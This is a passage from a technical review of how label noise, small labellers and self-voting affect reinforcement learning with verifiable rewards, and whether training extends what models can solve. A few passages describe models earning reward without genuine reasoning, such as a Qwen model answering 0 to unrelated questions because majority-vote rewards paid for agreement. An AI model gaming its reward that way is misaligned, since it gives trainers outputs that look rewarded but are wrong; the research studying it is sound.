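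The handicap shrinks as the policy improves. According to the same equation, going from 5% to 50% right answers takes about 2.3 times as many steps with this checker as with a perfect one. But the equation describes averages over large groups. With eight responses per group, the weaker policy writes no right answer in 66% of groups. A perfect checker would produce no update from these groups, whereas the faulty one, if its errors are independent, rewards at least one wrong answer in 83% of them. More than half of all groups therefore produce updates that reinforce some wrong answers over others at random. These updates cancel on average, but by chance they could make the policy stop producing its few right answers before training has made them common.

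### Smaller labellers make more errors

A team limited to a small policy often has to use a small reward model or judge as well, and in self-labelling the policy is also the judge. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 2,985 pairs of responses from a standard benchmark. The smallest ranked 12.5% of pairs wrongly and the largest 4.9%. If these errors were random flips, the small labeller would need about 1.4 times as many pairs as the large one under the robust DPO bound. Reward models also make systematic errors, so the small labeller could need even more.

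The study's main subject is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply. Shewale and colleagues treat its effect as a random shift, with standard deviation σ, in the difference m between the scores of two responses. The ranking reverses when the shift outweighs the difference, which happens with probability

Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair with a score difference of σ reverses 16% of the time, and one with a difference of 2σ about 2% of the time. A labeller is therefore fragile when σ is large relative to the spread of its score differences. With one common 4-bit format, this ratio fell from 0.34 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.10 in an 8-billion one built on the same family. The share of rankings that reversed fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

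A reversal here is a ranking that differs from the same model's ranking at full precision, which may itself have been wrong. In a 1-billion-parameter model, 60 rankings became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy hardly changed. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 133 became wrong and 71 became right. Most reversals affect close pairs, where a wrong label usually does little harm.

Close pairs matter more when the wrong answers are persuasive, as they may be once a policy has trained against the labeller. Shewale and colleagues tested this on 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one right solution and three wrong ones that another model wrote to be persuasive. A second 4-bit format made every reward model below 8 billion parameters select wrong answers more often, with 146 choices changing from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no clear change.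 The effect depends on the format, since the first format had the opposite effect in another family of reward models. The study used the reward models to select finished answers, so it does not show how the extra errors would affect a policy in training.

Li and colleagues trained policies on labels from vision-language models of different sizes. These models, which take images as well as text, compared images from two simulated control tasks. In the first task, balancing a pole on a cart, the error rate was 45.8% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 7.0% for the one with 32 billion and 0.8% for the one with 72 billion. In the second, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, the rates were 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%.

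The 7-billion-parameter teacher's labels were almost as unreliable as coin flips, but a policy trained with them could still balance the pole. Its final score was −201, where closer to zero is better, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Li and colleagues explain this by the teacher's errors falling mostly on pairs of similar images, so the learned reward was still right about most situations. That explanation fits the 32-billion-parameter teacher less well, because its labels led to a score of −158, while random flips at the same 7% rate led to −22. The larger teachers had only one run each, so chance could account for this difference. On the football task, none of the three teachers produced a working policy.

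For language models, Plesner and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with verifiers of 4 and 30 billion parameters, and models of about 7 billion parameters lost accuracy in the first round when they graded their own responses. These results all concern the labeller. A small labeller's errors would also mislead a large policy, so a test of whether small policies tolerate less noise has to hold the labels' error rate fixed and vary the policy's size.

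### Size within one family

Comparing models from the same family removes many differences in architecture and training data. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on Python problems, flipping the rewards for whole groups. At a 5% flip rate, both models stayed close to their scores with clean rewards. At 40%, the smaller model at first seemed more robust, with a best score of 0.804 against 0.769. After the researchers added more runs of the larger model, its average rose to 0.817, above the smaller model's score. The larger model's scores at this flip rate had a standard deviation of 0.035 between seeds, as large as the original gap. Plesner and colleagues conclude that their results don't support calling either size more robust.

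In Im and Li's experiments with flipped preference pairs, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was less robust to this noise than the 8-billion-parameter one, but only at ranking one-token answers.

When models train on their own majority votes, the smaller ones have stayed stable longer. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base. OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training, stayed stable about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to fit wrong labels. Another possibility is that larger models give more consistent answers at the start, so majority voting sharpens their answers sooner, whether right or wrong.

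These results may be compatible, because the labels were wrong in different ways. A larger model could be better at ignoring randomly flipped labels and also quicker to reinforce its own mistakes.

### Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues measure the model prior by the timing of collapse, which they call the Model Collapse Step. It is the first step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. A wrong response that differs from the majority answer correctly receives a reward of zero, so the share can fall this low only if almost every response matches a wrong majority. Accuracy may therefore have been falling for some time before a model reaches the threshold.

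Researchers measured how many training steps seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families took to collapse, using settings chosen to speed up collapse. Three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary RLVR with correct answers. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with RLVR.

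The correlation comes from only seven models in two widely separated groups, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the groups. If so, it would be less useful for choosing between two similar models. Applying the measure as defined also requires trusted answers to at least some problems, because it compares each reward with the true one, although He and colleagues say it needs no true answers.

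Earlier training affected the timing of collapse more than size did. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is the same size but was fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, kept over 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, despite being more than five times as large as either. A fine-tuned version of it improved at first and collapsed later. Fine-tuning does not always help, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached full agreement with its own votes by about step 180, as the base model did.

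In these collapses, a policy reinforces its own errors. They measure how long a model can train on its own judgement, which may differ from how well it tolerates errors in a fixed answer key.

### Familiar subjects and fast memorisation

Tolerance of a faulty answer key differed most between model families and between subjects. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and computer-generated graph puzzles. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts, so the wrong labels were active ones.

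Most models trained with up to 30% wrong labels scored close to their runs on clean labels. In mathematics and science, Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters kept their gains even at 70%. Llama began to degrade at 50% wrong labels in both subjects, as did Qwen on the graph puzzles. "Degrade" here refers to the shape of the test curves, not a fixed loss in points.

The graph result is the clearest sign that size is not decisive. Rahman and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for the puzzles because the smaller models never solved one in 16 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained specially for mathematics tolerated less noise on the puzzles than smaller Qwen models did on mathematics. They attribute this to pre-training, which covers mathematics heavily and such puzzles hardly at all. The amount of data may also have contributed. The Qwen model had at most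 441 correct labels when half of its usable puzzles were labelled correctly, compared with about 614 when 30% of the 2,048 mathematics problems were.

Rahman and colleagues noticed that the less tolerant models also learned their training problems faster. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The table gives this step for training on eight problems with correct labels.

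| Model | Mathematics | Science | Graph puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 268 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 161 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 61 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | – | 150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | – | 29 |

Llama-3.2-3B saturated quickly but gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500 before it did, compared with 29.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. When they added wrong labels in mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as it had with correct ones, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. In general, more wrong labels lowered the training reward throughout.

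Saturation speed is only a rough guide to how well a model tolerates wrong labels. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated at step 161 in science and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 150 on the puzzles. These steps are close, even though the two models had very different tolerance.

Memorisation is easier if a model's final answer does not depend on its reasoning. Rahman and colleagues call a response faithful if the written steps support the answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the coat problem, a response is unfaithful if it works out £60 and then £54 but answers £52. A policy that writes such responses can earn reward without changing its method when the answer key wrongly lists £52. If the key is correct, the policy can learn the right answer without learning how to find it.

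Qwen2.5-3B was an extreme case when trained on science questions with rewards for matching the majority of its own responses. On a question about how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated mechanics problem. Its responses all earned full reward because they agreed with each other. Only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting.

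To measure faithfulness, Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model grade 16 responses to each of eight problems per subject at several points in training. In mathematics, a smaller share of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. Llama's responses were also more diverse than Qwen's, so diversity alone did not protect against noise. In science, however, faithfulness was high in every model, and on the puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures into one, the diversity of the faithful responses, which matched the ranking of the models in all three subjects. Because they turned to this measure after two simpler ones had failed, and had eight problems per subject, it needs testing on new models before it is used to predict noise tolerance.

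Rahman and colleagues also used base models for Qwen but instruction-tuned models for Llama, because the base Llama models did not reliably follow the required answer format. Some of the gains that Qwen kept at 70% wrong labels may therefore come from learning the answer format, and Llama had less to gain from this.

### Two verdicts on a model's own wrong answers

Zhu and Kang also trained on a model's own wrong answers and called noisy data destructive. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was larger than the Qwen models that tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics. If the two results conflict, they do not suggest that smaller models tolerate less noise.

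Part of the disagreement arises because the papers measure different things. Zhu and Kang report the gap between noisy and clean training, and interpolating between their results gives a loss of about 7 points at 70% wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues test whether a policy still improves on its starting point. A policy that would gain 30 points with clean labels could still gain 23 with noisy ones, so both descriptions could fit the same run.

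The choice of problems probably matters too. Before training, Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times, spread as evenly as possible over that range. Every correctly labelled problem therefore had some right answers to reinforce. On average, about half of the model's responses were right, so at most about half could match a wrong label. If a dataset also includes problems that the model never solves, correct labels on those problems have no right answers to reinforce, while a wrong label can match most of the responses.

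Zhu and Kang also removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong labels that were actually right. Rahman and colleagues used the most frequent answer that their checker rejected as the wrong label, so some of these labels could be right answers in a form the checker did not recognise. If 16.4% of them were right, a nominal 70% of wrong labels would really be about 59%. That would make Qwen's tolerance less impressive, but it would not explain why Llama degraded at a nominal 50%.

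Repetition should have had the opposite effect, because Rahman and colleagues' models went through the 2,048 problems about 15 times, compared with three passes in Zhu and Kang's runs, and so had more chances to memorise wrong answers.

### More pre-training at the same size

If pre-training explains the difference between families, models of the same size should differ in noise tolerance when their pre-training differs. Rahman and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy of the base model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned each copy separately on full reasoning traces and on only the final solutions, using the same 43,500 problems. All four resulting models and the standard instruction-tuned model then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics with 70% wrong labels.

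| Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Result with 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Final solutions | No meaningful improvement |
| Base | Reasoning traces | No meaningful improvement |
| Base with extra pre-training | Final solutions | Modest improvement |
| Base with extra pre-training | Reasoning traces | Largest improvement |
| Standard instruction-tuned | – | Flat or declining |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on reasoning traces is necessary and that extra pre-training amplifies its effect. That conclusion fits their results with only eight training problems or with majority votes. With wrong labels, however, models improved only with the extra pre-training, and fine-tuning on reasoning traces made the improvement larger.

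The pre-training also takes most of the compute, since the reasoning traces came to only about 1 billion tokens. A team could avoid this by starting from a model that already has strong mathematical pre-training, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

Models fine-tuned on traces wrote more faithful reasoning and took longer to saturate, as the memorisation account predicts. But the treatments also changed how much mathematics the models knew and how long their responses were, so the experiment does not show that faithfulness caused the improvement. The experiment covers only one model and one subject, but it does show that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn from a mostly wrong answer key, so Llama's earlier failure was not due to its size alone.

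### Separating size, pre-training and starting accuracy

Larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, also lost accuracy to noise on database queries in Zhu and Kang's study. The study did not include small models for comparison, so it does not show whether larger models tolerate noise better than smaller ones.

The same model's tolerance for noise can also vary between experiments. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' mathematics experiment when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. On Plesner and colleagues' Python problems, its best score was between 0.643 and 0.678 at every flip rate tested, compared with 0.658 on clean rewards. Each noisy setting had a single run, and the clean runs later fell to 0.505. A drop in a noisy run can therefore come from instability that occurs even without noise, and detecting that instability requires a clean run of the same model.

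Starting accuracy on the training problems is the easiest of the three factors to rule out. Rahman and colleagues filtered the problems so that each model solved its own set about half the time on average, yet Llama still tolerated fewer wrong labels than Qwen. The slowdown in the worked example affects a policy that rarely succeeds, so it cannot explain that difference. It could still matter a great deal in practice, because many teams give every model the same problems, and a small model will fail on more of them.

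The evidence is strongest for pre-training, because the Llama-3.2-3B experiment changed it while holding size constant. But the extra pre-training probably made the model better at mathematics in general, so the comparison does not separate a greater tolerance of wrong labels from a greater ability to improve with any labels. Comparing each version's noisy run with its own clean run would separate the two.

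Size is the least understood factor. Within model families, the larger model tolerated noise better in Im and Li's comparison, the smaller models did in He and colleagues' two comparisons, and Plesner and colleagues' comparison was inconclusive. Each study used a different kind of wrong label, and larger models in a family usually start out more accurate. To isolate size, researchers would need to train several sizes from one family on problems of matched difficulty, with the same share of active wrong labels and enough seeds to measure differences of a few points. Given Plesner and colleagues' spread of 0.035 at a 40% flip rate, reliably detecting a three-point difference between two sizes would take more than 20 runs of each.

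## Whether noisy training can extend what a model can solve

Training can raise a policy's accuracy without enabling it to solve new problems, by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Whether noisy training can also enable a model to solve new problems matters most for small models, which leave more problems unsolved. Researchers disagree about whether even training with correct rewards can do this.

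### Measuring a model's limit with pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the model will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k at a large k therefore estimates the share of problems a model can solve at all, which researchers often call its reasoning boundary.

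Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark per attempt, and training raises this to 80% on half the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

A model that makes many attempts is also more likely to reach a right answer by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved, but in less than 5% of attempts. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and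 the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain much of the score on these problems. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a response has to pass a set of tests.

A model can also seem to gain or lose the ability to solve a problem by chance. With a p of 0.1%, 256 attempts produce a right answer only 23% of the time, so two tests of an unchanged model will often disagree. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, calculate how likely it is that a model with an unchanged p gets right answers only after training, when it is tested with 256 attempts before and 256 after. If the two tests produce one right answer in total, it has a 50% chance of falling in the later test, but if they produce five, the chance that all five do so is 3%.

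Contamination is harder to rule out. A base model that has memorised some of a benchmark's answers may occasionally produce them without being able to derive them. Gupta and Joshi warn that this threatens every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues started the current debate by comparing base models with versions trained by RLVR in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

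The table follows Qwen2.5-7B as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at k = 1 on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss at k = 256 came later. The loss at k = 256 in those first 150 steps was 0.8 points, or only about seven of the 821 problems. One of the other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried finished slightly above the base model.

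Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. In a block of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that the base model missed, but missed four that the base model solved. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not create new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked only two problems.

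The limit does not seem to come from the model's size. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised its score at every k. A model this small could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it needed examples it did not produce itself.

Later work has continued the sceptical argument. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations of arithmetic errors and concluded that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs without reshaping those representations. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, and derives a bound on how often two models' pass@k curves can cross. A policy that became more likely to solve every problem would improve at every k, so the loss occurs only when the policy becomes less likely to solve some problems.

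### The zero-success barrier

The law of motion in *Rate or Fate?* explains why reinforcement learning struggles to teach a model to solve problems it can't already solve. When b, the probability of a wrong answer, is 1, the policy produces no correct answers to reinforce, so it learns nothing even from perfect rewards.

Language models give some probability to almost any text, so b is rarely exactly 1. The barrier in practice is that right answers do not turn up in the samples. If the policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a right answer. Progress is also slow when one does appear. With perfect rewards, the time that the policy needs to reach 50% right answers is proportional to

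(2b − 1) / √(b(1 − b))

Starting from 0.1% right answers therefore takes about 12 times as long as starting from 10%.

The law applies to each problem separately, so a policy may be able to get past the barrier by learning a method on one problem and using it on another that it has never solved.

### Bringing hard problems within reach

Chen and colleagues found such cases when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. They tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable, so pass@256 fell overall.

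One proposed explanation is that most updates cannot raise pass@256. If one in eight responses to a problem is right, the policy's chance of solving it on each attempt is probably around one eighth, so at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed already. Further training on that problem makes the policy more reliable but narrows the range of solutions it tries. On two harder benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

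Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems with no right answer among eight sampled responses, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. The policy would learn nothing from these groups under ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean from identical rewards leaves zero. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so every update made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for answers that the policy had not tried. This does not prove that the policy learned from problems it could never solve. A policy that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but it will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

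The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with no right answers in the group, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

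On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, GRPO loses two problems and the new method gains three, with one training run each. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly found that most of its method's advantage came from keeping problems that the base model could already solve. That evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* describes work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that much longer training can keep the trained model ahead of the base model even at large k.

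The largest reported gains used outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample 256 responses to every problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, half of them barely within reach and half just beyond it.
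3. Train with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that about 38 problems the base models had solved were no longer solved after training. The counts for individual models do not all match their pass@256 scores, although the totals roughly agree.

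Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. Before training, a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning scored 15.2% on MATH-500, below the 17.7% of an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model. Many of its responses probably reached the length limit or put the answer in the wrong format, and training could fix these problems without teaching the model any mathematics. The effect of ordinary RLVR also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On AIME 2025, ordinary RLVR raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 10%.

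The curriculum is still consistent with the zero-success barrier, because the teacher's solutions gave the policy some right answers on problems where it had none. GRPO could then reinforce those answers.

### False rewards on unsolved problems

A group of 16 wrong responses should produce no update. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, the chance that it accepts none of the 16 is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The other 56% of these groups produce an update that rewards only wrong answers.

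Several methods, including DAPO, drop groups in which all the rewards are equal. On problems that the policy never solves, this removes the 44% of groups that would have had no effect on training and keeps the 56% in which every positive reward is false. Suppose the policy solves 60 of 100 problems half the time and never solves the other 40. A perfect checker leaves 60 groups to learn from, while the faulty checker leaves about 82, of which 27% have only false positive rewards. Ordinary GRPO learns from the same 82, so dropping the other groups does not change this proportion. But a method that replaces the dropped groups with new ones trains on more false rewards at each step.

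Random errors of this kind cancel on average, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. If a quarter of the policy's responses match the wrong key, 99% of groups of 16 responses produce an update towards that answer. Wrong labels can therefore do the most harm on the hardest problems, where correct labels also help least.

Faulty labels also interfere with methods that look for unsolved problems. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a group of eight wrong responses has a 34% chance of containing a false reward. Bayesian Boundary Gating would then treat the problem as partly solved and give it about a third of the weight. Wrong answer keys cause the opposite mistake. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 problems have keys that the policy never matches, and that it cannot solve 10% of the rest. It will appear to fail on 1,450 problems, about a third of which have wrong keys. A team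 that trains on the hardest problems should check the answer keys first.

### Pass@k after training on wrong labels

Zhu and Kang measured pass@k for their Qwen2.5-Math-7B models. The model trained on clean data scored highest throughout, 4.6 to 16.6 points ahead of the alternatives. The model trained only on wrong labels beat the base model at k = 1 but scored up to 6.1 points below it at larger k. On the AIME and AMC competition problems, the base model led at almost every k.

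Rewarding only the format of the answer gave better pass@k than training on wrong labels did. Zhu and Kang infer that the wrong labels harmed the model rather than just failing to teach it anything. The confirmation bias loop they describe would explain this, because it leaves less probability for rare correct answers.

With half the labels wrong, none of the five modified algorithms had a higher pass@k than ordinary GRPO, and all stayed well below GRPO trained on clean data. Two of the five discard groups in which all rewards are equal. Their failure fits the calculation above, since a group in which only some responses match a wrong key has unequal rewards and is therefore kept.

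The result for clean data conflicts with that of Chen and colleagues, who found that GRPO lowered pass@256 in the same base model. Training length may account for part of the difference, because Zhu and Kang trained for three passes over their data and Chen and colleagues for 20. Scoring may account for more of it, since Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. The number of attempts, k, also matters. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO led the base model for up to four attempts on MATH-500 and up to eight on AIME 2025, so a comparison at small k would show only an improvement.

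### Problems lost and gained without labels

Majority-vote training gives a policy no outside information about which answers are right, so it can only learn to solve new problems by using what it already knows. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems in three models during test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Across two mathematics benchmarks, the models learned to solve 0.7% of the problems, while accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could solve at the start. Results on MATH-500 varied widely between models.

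| Model | Problems that declined | Problems newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points with almost no newly learned problems, the clearest example of sharpening in the table. Most of the declines were in Llama. Its average accuracy still rose even though it declined on more than half of the problems, which is hard to explain unless many of the declines were small or the score came from an earlier point in training.

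A model can still solve a problem after its accuracy on that problem declines, although Gupta and Joshi describe the 21.6% as lost. In Llama's MATH-500 run, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the majority answers were still changing and in 3.3% after they had settled. If the right answer still appeared in 3.3% of samples for every problem, 256 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. The same average could also come from a few problems with many right answers and many problems with none. Only a pass@k test before and after training would distinguish these cases.

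Lin and colleagues use the timing of these changes to limit the damage. Their method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes. While that answer is still changing, the method reduces its reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested answer has settled, the method skips many of the updates on that problem, though it still cannot check whether the answer is right. On Llama, TTRL-Guard cut the share of declining problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%.

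Weak base models have the most trouble with this kind of training. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) found that these models could not learn effectively from problems they rarely or never solved, and that training sometimes left them worse than before. Starting with easy problems and gradually adding harder ones improved results at every model size.

### Whether noise causes the ceiling or lowers it

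Label noise does not cause the limit on what RLVR can teach. Yue et al. and Chen et al. injected no errors and still saw pass@256 fall, and the zero-success barrier exists even with perfect rewards. Cleaning the labels would therefore not be enough to enable the policy to solve problems it could not solve before. The experiments that raised pass@256 also changed which problems the policy trained on, how it learned from failures, or whether it had a teacher.

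The claim that noise lowers the limit on what a model can solve has better support, but this comes mainly from one model in Zhu and Kang's experiments, with at least half of the labels wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that some Qwen models tolerate 70% wrong labels. Their result does not contradict the claim, because they trained only on problems that the model had already solved at least once in 16 attempts.

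Random errors at ordinary rates weaken each update, so a noisy run learns less than a clean run of the same length and might, for a time, keep more of the base model's range. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the later updates lowered pass@256 by more than they raised pass@1. To separate the effect of noise from the effect of learning less, researchers would need to compare clean and noisy runs at the same pass@1 as well as at the same number of steps.
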